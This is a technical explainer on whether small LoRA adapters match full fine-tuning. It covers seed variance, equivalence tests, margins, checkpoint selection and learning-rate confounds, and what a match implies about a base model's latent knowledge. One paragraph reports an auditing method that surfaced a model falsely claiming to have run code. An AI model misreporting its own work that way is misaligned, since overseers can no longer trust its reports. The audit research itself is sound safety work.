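# When a small adapter matches full fine-tuning: confounds in the comparison and what a match shows about prior knowledge

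## Adapters, full fine-tuning and the question of what the model already knew

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and a large model has billions of them. In *pretraining*, developers train the network on a very large body of text, adjusting every weight a little at a time so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming words. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a much smaller and more specific set of examples, such as solved mathematics problems or good answers to customers' questions. The *base model* is the model before fine-tuning.

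Two settings of a training run matter for any comparison of methods. The *learning rate* sets how far each update moves the weights. If it is too low, the run ends before the model has learned much. If it is too high, the updates overshoot and can damage what the model learned in pretraining. The *random seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator, so it determines things like the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different models, and sometimes very different ones. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which the scores fall into two separate clusters depending on the seed. One run per method is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

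Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. This takes a lot of storage and memory, because each task needs its own copy of the whole model and training software has to keep extra numbers in memory for each weight it may change. Parameter-efficient methods train a small set of parameters, called an adapter, and leave everything else frozen. Researchers have often reported that adapters do as well as full fine-tuning. Some have concluded that the base model already had the skill and the training only brought it out.

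### How LoRA works

The most widely used adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A network keeps most of its weights in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. In place of a pretrained matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W stays frozen, and only A and B change during training. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The experimenter chooses the rank r, usually far below d and k, which makes the two matrices thin. When W is square, as is common, d is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The constant α scales the update, and dividing α by r reduces the retuning needed when the experimenter tries another rank.

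A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so their product is zero and the adapted model initially computes exactly what the base model computes. Any later difference comes from the fine-tuning. A cannot start at zero too, because the adjustment to each matrix depends on the values in the other, and neither would ever change. The rank limits the changes training can make. A rank-1 update can shift a layer's output along only one direction, by an amount that varies with the input, while a rank-16 update can shift it along sixteen.

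Full fine-tuning can change all 16,777,216 numbers in a 4096 by 4096 matrix. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, for a total of 0.78% as many as the matrix. Across a whole model, the adapters hold 2 × L × d × r numbers, where L is the number of square matrices that receive an adapter. Hu and colleagues mostly adapted two matrices per layer, both in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates each word to the others. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, rank-4 adapters on those two matrices cut the file stored per task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

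Other methods restrict training differently. Soft prompt tuning freezes the model's weights and trains a short sequence of vectors placed among the input's word vectors. Bias-only training updates only the constants that layers add after multiplying by their weight matrices. A third method updates only a randomly chosen subset of the weights.

### Where the claim of parity came from

The idea that fine-tuning needs very few trainable parameters is a little older than LoRA. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured how few are enough. They trained only d parameters and used a fixed random projection to map them onto all the model's weights, which restricted training to a d-dimensional slice of the full space. They varied d, trying four learning rates at each value, and defined d90 as the smallest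 d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning gets 85% of the answers right, d90 is the smallest d that gets at least 76.5% right.

RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, needed only about 200 dimensions on MRPC, a set of roughly 3,700 sentence pairs used to test whether a model can recognize paraphrases. On a similar task with about 363,000 question pairs, it needed 774. The smaller and older BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 respectively. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and found that its d90 on six tasks fell as pretraining went on, even though pretraining included none of those tasks. They interpreted this as compression, meaning that the more a model has learned about language in general, the less has to be added to specify a particular task. Much of the later reasoning about prior knowledge builds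 on that interpretation. By definition, d90 allows a score one tenth below that of full fine-tuning, so the result shows that training in this few dimensions can come close to full fine-tuning, but not that it can match it.

Hu and colleagues built on this idea, guessing that the change fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix might also have a low rank. Their test on GPT-3 became the best-known example of an adapter matching full fine-tuning. The table shows some of their scores for turning questions into database queries (WikiSQL), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and summarising chats (SAMSum, scored by word overlap with a reference summary).

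| Method on GPT-3 | Trained parameters | WikiSQL | MNLI | SAMSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 million | 73.8 | 89.5 | 52.0 |
| Bias-only | 14.2 million | 71.3 | 91.0 | 51.3 |
| Soft prompt | 3.2 million | 63.1 | 88.6 | 48.3 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4 | 91.7 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0 | 91.6 | 53.4 |

Because runs at this scale were expensive, Hu and colleagues reported one typical spread over random seeds for each task instead of one for each entry: about 0.5 points on WikiSQL, 0.1 on MNLI and 0.2 on SAMSum. LoRA and full fine-tuning are therefore indistinguishable on WikiSQL. On MNLI, LoRA scores two points higher, far more than the spread. This is surprising because adding BA to W gives an ordinary set of weights that full fine-tuning could also have reached. Full fine-tuning missed better weights, perhaps because of overfitting or settings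 such as the learning rate, so part of this "match" may reflect a weak baseline. The comparison on the smaller RoBERTa models is further complicated because Hu and colleagues took the full fine-tuning scores from earlier publications.

Rank hardly mattered in these tests. With adapters on the same two attention matrices, WikiSQL accuracy was 73.4 at rank 1 and 73.5 at rank 64. Hu and colleagues did not expect this to hold everywhere. They noted in a footnote that if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining text, retraining the whole model could certainly beat an adapter of small rank. The footnote already implies that a small adapter is enough when pretraining has covered what the task requires.

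Both results are from models that have long been superseded, and more recent claims of parity come with conditions. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports that in its own experiments LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind once the training data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

### Elicitation and teaching

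Fine-tuning can improve a score by bringing out knowledge or skill the base model already had (*elicitation*) or by adding knowledge or skill it lacked (*teaching*). *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this distinction and illustrates it with arithmetic examples.

A base model that can add might continue the question "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", all of which are correct responses of some kind. One training example with a plain number for an answer may be enough to settle which kind the user wants. The model's score on an addition test then jumps through elicitation, meaning that the training has brought out an ability the model already had and added no arithmetic.

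If a model has never learned to multiply, training it on worked products until it can multiply new pairs of numbers is teaching, because the examples have to supply the procedure. But once a model has learned multiplication in one notation, training it to multiply in another is mostly elicitation. Donoway and colleagues report that this kind of prior training lowered the amount of information the model needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Whether a run elicits or teaches therefore depends on the base model as much as on the task.

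Testing a model before fine-tuning does not settle whether a skill is latent or absent. A model that can add but answers in the wrong format and a model that cannot add at all may both score zero. The difference matters greatly for safety. If a dangerous skill is latent in a released model, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out, whereas teaching an absent skill takes more of both. *Bits That Count*, an empirical study of this distinction, describes cases in which the few bits of information in a single training example brought out much of a model's best performance.

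Adapter sufficiency is the finding that an adapter matches full fine-tuning's performance on a task. It seems to offer a way to tell whether the base model already had the skill before fine-tuning. The argument is that an adapter with very few trained parameters cannot have held the skill, so the base model must already have had it, and the adapter only gave access to it.

Two papers use versions of this reasoning. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, the adapter is a random subset of the model's weights. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the base model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The paper suggests that this relationship might help distinguish elicitation from teaching. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* applies the idea to step-by-step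 mathematical and logical reasoning. A rank-1 LoRA, with 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning, substantially improved 32-billion-parameter models. Fine-tuning on as few as 29 worked solutions also helped the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. The paper interprets these results to mean that the large models already had the ability in latent form.

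Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, have turned a comparative version of the idea into an auditing tool. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a bad behaviour while updating only a random fraction of the trainable parameters, and measure how much of the effect of updating all of them remains. One test case was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which an earlier search over prompts had found falsely claiming to have run code. When they trained only 5% of the LoRA parameters on that behaviour, the model reached 0.64 of the score it reached when they trained the whole adapter. For two behaviours that the search had not found in the model, angry outbursts at the user and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0.00. The contrast disappeared when they trained too many parameters or too few, and they have not yet compared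 the method with other audits under realistic conditions.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Elicitation is also the hope behind a line of work on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. People train today's assistants partly by judging their answers, and that stops working when the answers are too complex for people to judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogue at OpenAI in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system. The experiment has three steps:

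1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for a task. Record its test score (the weak performance), and have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those faulty labels. Its score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels instead. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

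PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the faulty labels.

Training rewards the strong model for reproducing the weak model's labels, including the errors, so the PGR would not obviously exceed 0. Burns and colleagues expected it to because a strong pretrained model should already represent the task well. The weak supervisor would then only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows", without teaching it any new capability. On this view the labels, though often wrong, indicate the intended task clearly enough for the strong model to perform it using what it already knows.

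The results partly support this. Across 22 language-understanding datasets, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, recovery was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Recovery was usually about 10% on predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer. With longer training, the strong model did begin to imitate its supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that point requires the correct labels. A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong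 Generalization* (2025), also warns against training the strong model on weak labels for too long.

Burns and colleagues had some separate evidence that the models already had the relevant knowledge. On seven of the language tasks, they gave the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, without changing any weights, and the models came close to their fine-tuned accuracy on many of them. But they also cautioned that human-level skill may be unusually easy to elicit, because pretraining text is full of people doing such tasks well, and that superhuman skill, which no text demonstrates, may be harder.

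The ceiling in the third step is hard to interpret. Burns and colleagues describe it, intuitively, as everything the strong model knows, but it comes from fine-tuning on correct labels, which can teach new skills as well as elicit existing knowledge. If the fine-tuning teaches, the gap includes skill that the base model never had, and a PGR of 0.5 could mean that the weak labels elicited everything the base model knew. But if a very small adapter trained on the same correct labels also reaches the ceiling, then by the inference from adapter sufficiency the ceiling would consist of elicited knowledge, and the missing half of the gap would be knowledge that the weak labels failed to elicit.

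## What "matching" means: differences, margins and recovered gaps

The argument from adapter sufficiency begins with a finding that an adapter did as well as full fine-tuning. Researchers use phrases like "matches" and "on par with" for at least five different findings:

- Equal mean scores: the adapter runs and the full fine-tuning runs have the same average score, or nearly the same.
- No significant difference: a standard statistical test fails to rule out that the two methods are equally good.
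- Equivalence within a margin: the data rule out a true difference larger than a stated amount in either direction.
- Non-inferiority: the data rule out that the adapter is worse by more than a stated amount, though it may be better by any amount.
- A high share of the gap recovered: the adapter achieves most of the improvement over the base model that full fine-tuning achieves.

For example, suppose an experimenter trains a model with an adapter and with full fine-tuning, using five random seeds for each. Full fine-tuning averages 0.8 points higher on the test, and the scores within each method have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference is then 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.26 points. If the experimenter repeated the whole experiment many times, the measured difference would typically be off from the true one by about that much.

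The measured difference is smaller than its standard error, so an ordinary test finds nothing significant. But the 90% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about −1.6 to 3.2 points, so full fine-tuning could be more than 3 points better, or the adapter more than 1 point better. Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often mistakenly conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect. This mistake also makes weak experiments more likely to report a match, because a significant difference is harder to find with fewer seeds.

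### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the methods match. It starts from the hypothesis that they differ by at least some margin, say 2 points, which the experimenter chooses before the runs. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, and *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) adapts it to comparisons of training methods. One test checks whether the data rule out an advantage of 2 points or more for full fine-tuning, and the other checks the same for the adapter. Each test has a 5% error rate, and the methods count as equivalent only if both advantages are ruled out.

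Each test divides the distance from the measured difference to one edge of the margin by the standard error. With five seeds per method, the test succeeds if the result exceeds 1.86. The measured difference of 0.8 is 2.8 points, or 2.2 standard errors, from the edge where the adapter leads by 2, so that test succeeds. The other test fails because the difference is only 1.2 points, or 0.95 standard errors, from the edge where full fine-tuning leads by 2. The experiment has therefore shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

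With 30 seeds per method and the same average scores, the standard error falls to 0.52 points. The two distances become 5.4 and 2.3 standard errors, both above the threshold of 1.67, so both tests succeed. A quicker way to reach the same result is to check whether the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. Here it runs from about −0.1 to 1.7, inside the range from −2 to 2. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because each test leaves 5% at its own end.

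Non-inferiority only requires ruling out a large lead for full fine-tuning, so an adapter that beats full fine-tuning by a wide margin also passes. Such a lead can be a sign of a weak baseline, even though the argument for adapter sufficiency only needs the adapter to be good enough. LoRA's two-point lead on MNLI with GPT-3, for example, would have passed a non-inferiority test but failed a two-sided test with a one-point margin.

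### How many seeds a match requires

In the five-seed example, the 90% interval extends 2.35 points on either side of the measured difference. That is more than the margin, so even a measured difference of zero would have failed the test. With that much spread, the experiment was too small to show equivalence even if the two methods were truly equivalent.

Knopov and Shvai give a formula for planning a large enough experiment. If the two methods are truly equal, the number of runs needed per method is

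n ≥ 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

where s is the standard deviation over seeds and δ is the margin. The two constants correspond to a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of passing. With s and δ both at 2 points, the formula gives 18 runs per method. If full fine-tuning is in fact 0.8 points better, the same reasoning gives about 35. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs.

Knopov and Shvai developed this after their own experiment failed to establish equivalence. They had trained an image model twice with each of two methods. The average scores differed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the margin of 0.01. In a later simulation, such an experiment had only about a 3% chance of passing, even when the methods were identical. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about 12 runs per method.

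The spread over seeds varies greatly between tasks. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 copies of BERT, each pretrained and fine-tuned separately with the same recipe. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on MNLI, 0.5 on SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive) and 6.1 on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. For a one-point margin, the formula gives 5 runs per method on SST-2 and 636 on RTE. Even a five-point margin on RTE requires 27. These figures include variation from pretraining, so a comparison using a single base model may need fewer runs. Even so, three seeds provide very little support for a claim of parity on RTE.

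The experimenter also has to estimate s, and a small pilot often gives too low a value. Knopov and Shvai tested this on 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. They used five pilot runs per method to plan experiments that were meant to pass 80% of the time. At one of the margins they tried, the experiments passed only 66% of the time. Using a cautious upper estimate of the spread raised the pass rate to 80% but required more runs.

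Adding test questions reduces the noise from the choice of questions but not the noise from the choice of seed. Some researchers compute a confidence interval by resampling the test questions while keeping the trained models fixed. Such an interval describes the difference between two particular models and gives little information about the methods that produced them. In one of Knopov and Shvai's simulations with large seed variation, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true difference between methods only about 53% of the time.

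A comparison still needs enough questions, and how many depends on how often the two models disagree. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) give the extreme example of two models that both score 50% because each is right on exactly the half of the test that the other gets wrong. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured milder disagreement between models compressed by storing their weights at lower precision. Two compressed copies of one model differed by only 0.58 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the first was right and the second wrong on 9.1% of the problems, and the reverse was true on 8.5%. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. With that many, each of the two one-sided tests has an 80% chance of passing, but the chance that both pass is only about 60%. Raising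 that chance to 80% takes about 3,800 problems.

### Choosing the margin

Whether two results count as equivalent often depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports equivalence tests on ten pairs of language models that differ in their internal design. Five pairs passed at a margin of 0.02 in log loss, and all ten passed at 0.03. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at a margin of 2 points. The result was inconclusive, but it would have been "equivalent" at 3 points and "not equivalent" at 1. An experimenter who picks the margin after seeing the scores can therefore often pick the conclusion too. Alderete and colleagues fixed theirs before any run, but this practice is far from universal. In model compression, where equivalence claims have the same form as in fine-tuning, Singh audited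 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

Researchers justify margins in several ways. Lakens recommends starting from the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Knopov and Shvai reasoned this way about their image model, judging that a gain below 0.01 would not justify using a more complicated method. They acknowledge that they chose this margin only when they analysed the data. Another approach is to compare the margin with a difference already known to be large. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points between top-scoring models because the next tier trails them by 30 to 48 points.

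A third approach bases the margin on noise. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. Alderete and colleagues chose 2 points because it is about two standard errors of a single run's test score. Such a margin shows which differences the measurement can detect, but a difference that is hard to measure can still matter. A noisier test also gets a more lenient margin.

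To infer anything about prior knowledge from a match, the margin should be compared with how much full fine-tuning improved the base model. Suppose the base model scores 76 and full fine-tuning brings it to 80. A two-point margin is then half of the improvement, so an adapter that achieved only half the improvement could pass. If the base model scores 50, the same margin is one fifteenth of the improvement, so a match is much more informative.

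### The share of the gap recovered

One way to take the base model into account is to report

gap recovered = (adapter − base) / (full fine-tuning − base)

This has the same form as the PGR of Burns and colleagues, with the base model in place of the weak supervisor. Suppose full fine-tuning scores 80 and the adapter scores 78.5. If the base model scores 50, the adapter has recovered 28.5 of the 30 points that full fine-tuning added, and the 1.5-point shortfall is 5% of the gap. If the base model scores 76, the adapter has recovered 2.5 of 4 points, and the same shortfall is 37.5% of the gap. Both results could be described as "within 1.5 points of full fine-tuning."

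An adapter's result looks better as a percentage of full fine-tuning's score than as a percentage of the gap. The d90 threshold, for example, is 90% of full fine-tuning's score. If full fine-tuning gets 85% right on a test where guessing gets 50%, a model that started out guessing would reach that threshold after recovering only 76% of the gap.

The share recovered becomes very unstable when the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning is small. Suppose the base model scores 76 and full fine-tuning averages 80 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 2. The 95% interval for that average runs from about 77.5 to 82.5, so the true gap could be from 1.5 to 6.5 points. If the adapter scores 78.5, the share recovered could be from 38% to 167%. With a base score of 50, the same uncertainty gives a range of only 88% to 104%. A percentage reported without the three scores and their spread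 can therefore mislead as easily as a raw difference.

A high share can also hide which part of the gap is missing. If most of the improvement comes from easy questions, an adapter may recover 95% of the gap and still fail all the hard questions that the fully fine-tuned model learned to answer. Those may be the questions that required new knowledge.

### Saturated benchmarks and answer formats

A benchmark is saturated when models score close to the maximum. If the base model gets 95% and both fine-tuned models get 97%, the methods have little room to differ, and a few mislabelled questions may account for most of the remaining errors. The fine-tuned models might differ a lot on harder problems of the same kind, or on inputs unlike the training data. To find out whether a small adapter is enough, the experimenter needs a test on which the fully fine-tuned model scores much higher than the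 base model but still makes mistakes.

A large gain can also be misleading if it comes only from learning the answer format. Many benchmarks are scored by a program that looks for the answer in a particular place or style. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers on GSM8K, the score for the same outputs rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. This was one model on one task, but it shows that a model's score can more than double without any change in its mathematics.

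Suppose a base model scores 23% under a strict extraction rule and would score 57% under a lenient one. Under either rule, full fine-tuning scores 60% and an adapter scores 58.5%, because both have learned the format. The adapter recovers 96% of the gap measured from 23%, and only half of the gap measured from 57%. It has brought out an ability the base model had, since the base model could already solve most of these problems. But the 96% is almost no evidence of whether an adapter is enough for the small part of the improvement that came from better mathematics. Scoring the base model with a lenient rule, or showing it a few examples of the format in the prompt, separates that part from the gain due to learning the format.

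### How early claims of parity held up

*Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) audited parameter-efficient methods and addressed several of these problems, starting with how researchers used data. Normally, an experimenter trains on one set of examples, uses a second (the development set) to choose settings and decide when to stop, and reports the score on a third (the test set). The organisers of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two popular collections of language tasks, keep the test labels private and limit submissions, so many researchers reported development-set scores instead. Some also used the development set to pick the checkpoint, the saved version of the model from the best moment in training, which meant they reported the model's score on the same examples they had used to select it.

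To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues split the RTE development set in half. They chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on either the first half or the second, and always scored it on the second. The figures are averages over 20 seeds with RoBERTa-base, a small model by current standards.

| Method on RTE | Checkpoint chosen on separate questions | Checkpoint chosen on the scored questions | Inflation |
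| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 79.3 | 79.6 | 0.3 |
| LoRA | 75.1 | 77.7 | 2.6 |
| Bottleneck adapters | 76.6 | 78.4 | 1.9 |
| Bias-only | 66.8 | 68.2 | 1.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.8 | 67.2 | 9.4 |

Bottleneck adapters are small two-layer networks inserted into each layer of the model, and prefix tuning is a form of soft prompting that adds trained vectors at every layer. Reusing the questions helped every method, but full fine-tuning the least. It cut LoRA's gap to full fine-tuning from 4.2 points to 1.9, which an experimenter with few seeds might well have reported as a match. Chen and colleagues note that the original LoRA and bias-only papers had kept their data separate, so this criticism applies mainly to work on bottleneck adapters and soft prompts.

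They then ran a fairer comparison on 12 tasks. They set aside a tenth of each training set to choose checkpoints and used the original development set only for the final score. For every method, they searched over eight learning rates and two batch sizes. They ran 20 seeds on each task with fewer than 10,000 training examples and 10 on each larger task.

| Training examples | Tasks | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Bottleneck adapters | Bias-only | Prefix tuning |
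| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1,000 | 3 | 62.7 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 | 79.8 | 77.9 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 74.8 |
| Over 10,000 | 4 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| All | 12 | 79.4 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 74.7 |

LoRA, bottleneck adapters and bias-only training match or beat full fine-tuning on mean score over all 12 tasks, but only because of the three smallest tasks. On the other nine, full fine-tuning leads LoRA by an average of 1.4 points. The wins on the small tasks are due in large part to full fine-tuning's poor scores there. It scored 54.7% on COPA, where the model picks the more plausible of two alternatives and guessing would score about 50%. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to overfitting. On WSC, which tests what a pronoun refers to, full fine-tuning and three of the other methods all scored exactly 63.46% on each of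 the 20 seeds. The models were probably giving the same answer to every question, which would mean that no method had learned anything.

On the medium-sized tasks, LoRA and prefix tuning were significantly worse than full fine-tuning, while bottleneck adapters and bias-only training showed no significant difference. On the largest tasks, all four were significantly worse. Chen and colleagues did not test for equivalence, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough calculation. On the medium-sized tasks, the 90% interval for full fine-tuning's lead over bottleneck adapters is about −0.1 to 0.8 points, which is equivalence even at a one-point margin. For bias-only training the interval is about −0.1 to 1.7 points, which is equivalence at a two-point margin but not at one point. So although neither method differed significantly from full fine-tuning, the evidence supports a stronger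 claim of equivalence for bottleneck adapters.

In the largest group, the interval for full fine-tuning's lead over LoRA is about 0.6 to 0.8 points. This is precise enough to show both that LoRA is significantly worse and that it is equivalent to full fine-tuning within a one-point margin. The SST-2 results call for caution because full fine-tuning, LoRA and prefix tuning all average exactly 94.15 with no spread over ten seeds, which is hard to believe of separately trained models.

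Chen and colleagues also checked whether the pattern came from the amount of data or from other differences between the small and large tasks. They cut seven of the larger tasks down to 500 training examples each, and LoRA led full fine-tuning by 1.3 points on average. It trailed by 1.1 points with 5,000 examples, and by 0.8 with 50,000 on the four tasks that had enough data. Parity therefore held only in part, and it depended on the amount of training data. Prefix tuning did worst. Its best run often came close to full fine-tuning, but its average did not, and earlier papers had reported a single run or the best of several.

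Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on the test questions still inflates results with newer models. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics and with models of up to 14 billion weights. In each run they chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions, but by only 0.05 on the other half. They did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, but if an experimenter selected checkpoints this way for the adapter and used the final checkpoint for full fine-tuning, the adapter could gain more than a point without being any better.

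### Accuracy or log loss

Experimenters also have to decide which quantity the two methods should match on. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token (word or word piece) of the reference answer, averaged over those tokens, and lower is better. If the correct answer is a single token, two models that give it probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 may both be counted as right, but their log losses are 0.67 and 0.01.

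Log loss can therefore reveal differences that accuracy hides, especially on a saturated benchmark. It also changes smoothly as the model improves, and every token of a long answer contributes to it, so it is usually less noisy than accuracy. But it rewards the model for predicting the exact wording of the reference answer. A fully fine-tuned model might have a lower log loss than one trained with an adapter only because it has learned more of the style of the reference solutions.

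It is also hard to say how much a given difference in log loss matters, because the effect depends on how the difference is distributed over the tokens. Suppose the adapter's average log loss on a 200-token solution is 0.02 higher, the stricter of the margins mentioned above, for a total difference of 4. This may not change the answer if it is spread evenly, but if it is concentrated on one decisive digit, it would lower that digit's probability from 0.9 to less than 0.02, and the answer would almost certainly be wrong.

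Chang and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest log loss on separate validation examples was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the final checkpoint. The model that best predicts the reference solutions therefore does not always solve the most problems, and two methods can match on one measure and differ on the other.

The right measure depends on the claim. Accuracy on problems that leave room for improvement more directly tests whether an adapter brings out a skill as fully as full fine-tuning does, provided the answer format isn't responsible for the gain. Log loss is better suited to claims about how much information an adapter has absorbed from its training data, because in base 2 it gives the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predictions.

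## Learning rates chosen for one method and not the other

Adapters and full fine-tuning usually work best at different learning rates. If an experimenter trains both at the same rate, or tunes the rate for only one, part of the measured difference comes from that choice. A bad rate for the adapter lowers its score, which can look like evidence that the task required new knowledge. The adapter can also match full fine-tuning only because full fine-tuning was trained at a bad rate, and that match can look like evidence that the base model already had the knowledge.

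### Why an adapter needs its own rate

At each step, training software computes a gradient for each trained number, which measures how fast the loss rises or falls as that number increases. Most experimenters use an optimiser called Adam, or its variant AdamW, to turn gradients into updates. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so every trained number moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step. In full fine-tuning the trained numbers are the weights themselves, while in LoRA they are the entries of A and B, which change the weights only through the product (α/r)BA.

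*LoRA+* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) uses a toy model to show how the product BA affects training. The model has a single output and a rank-1 adapter, so B is one number b and A is a list of numbers a. For an input x, the adapter adds b(a·x) to the output. If the output is wrong by e, the gradient for b is e(a·x) and the gradient for a is ebx. Because b starts at zero, the gradient for a is zero at the first step and only b changes.

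The same happens in a full-sized model. With the usual starting values and a width of 4096, the entries of A are no larger than 1/√4096, or 1/64. If α is 32, a first step at rate η changes each entry of the weight matrix by at most 32 × η/64, or η/2, whatever the rank. Full fine-tuning at the same rate changes each entry by about η. LoRA therefore starts more slowly, then speeds up as B grows and changes to A begin to affect the output. By the end of the longer runs at Thinking Machines, B had become larger than A, measured by how much each matrix can stretch its input, and the effective learning rate had risen even though the nominal rate was constant.

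### Why the best rate hardly depends on rank

Thinking Machines explains why the factor α/r largely removes the need to lower the learning rate as an adapter's rank increases. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A. The rows of A start with random values from the same distribution at every rank, so at the first step each piece has the same expected effect on the weights. Dividing this sum by r gives an average, whose expected value does not depend on the number of pieces. A rank-256 adapter therefore starts with the same expected change to the weights as a rank-16 adapter at the same learning rate, despite having sixteen times as many pieces.

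In the company's experiments, the early learning curves at different ranks were so similar that the researchers worried a bug was keeping the rank setting from having any effect. The argument applies only to the first step, and the curves for ranks 16 and 256 later diverged. Even so, over full training runs, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Rank 1 needed a somewhat lower rate.

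### Four settings that reduce to two

An experimenter using LoRA can choose α, the size of A's starting values, the learning rate for A and the learning rate for B. Thinking Machines shows that, with Adam, only two combinations of these four affect training. Suppose the experimenter multiplies A's starting values and its learning rate by p, multiplies B's learning rate by q, and divides α by pq. A is then p times as large throughout the run and B is q times as large. Their product is pq times as large, and the smaller α cancels this exactly. The gradients change in size too, but Adam divides that out. (The result is exact if one leaves out the tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero.)

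Two quantities stay the same under this change, and they determine how the adapter learns:

- α × (A's starting size) × (B's learning rate) sets the size of the first updates, and so the initial slope of the learning curve.
- (A's starting size) ÷ (A's learning rate) sets how many steps A needs to move well away from where it started. With starting values of 1/64 and a rate of 0.0002, this is about 80 steps.

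A learning rate therefore means little without its α, because changing α in effect changes the rate. If two experimenters both train rank-16 adapters at a learning rate of 0.0002, one with α at 16 and the other with α at 64, the second adapter's first updates are four times as large.

The second quantity may also be worth tuning. Most experimenters use one learning rate for both matrices. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu argue that in wide models B should learn much faster than A, and they report gains of 1 to 2% and up to twice the training speed from giving B a higher rate. This lets A change more slowly relative to its starting size. Thinking Machines tried to improve on the standard settings and could not, so it is unclear how often an adapter with a single well-chosen rate is still undertuned.

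### Dividing by the rank or by its square root

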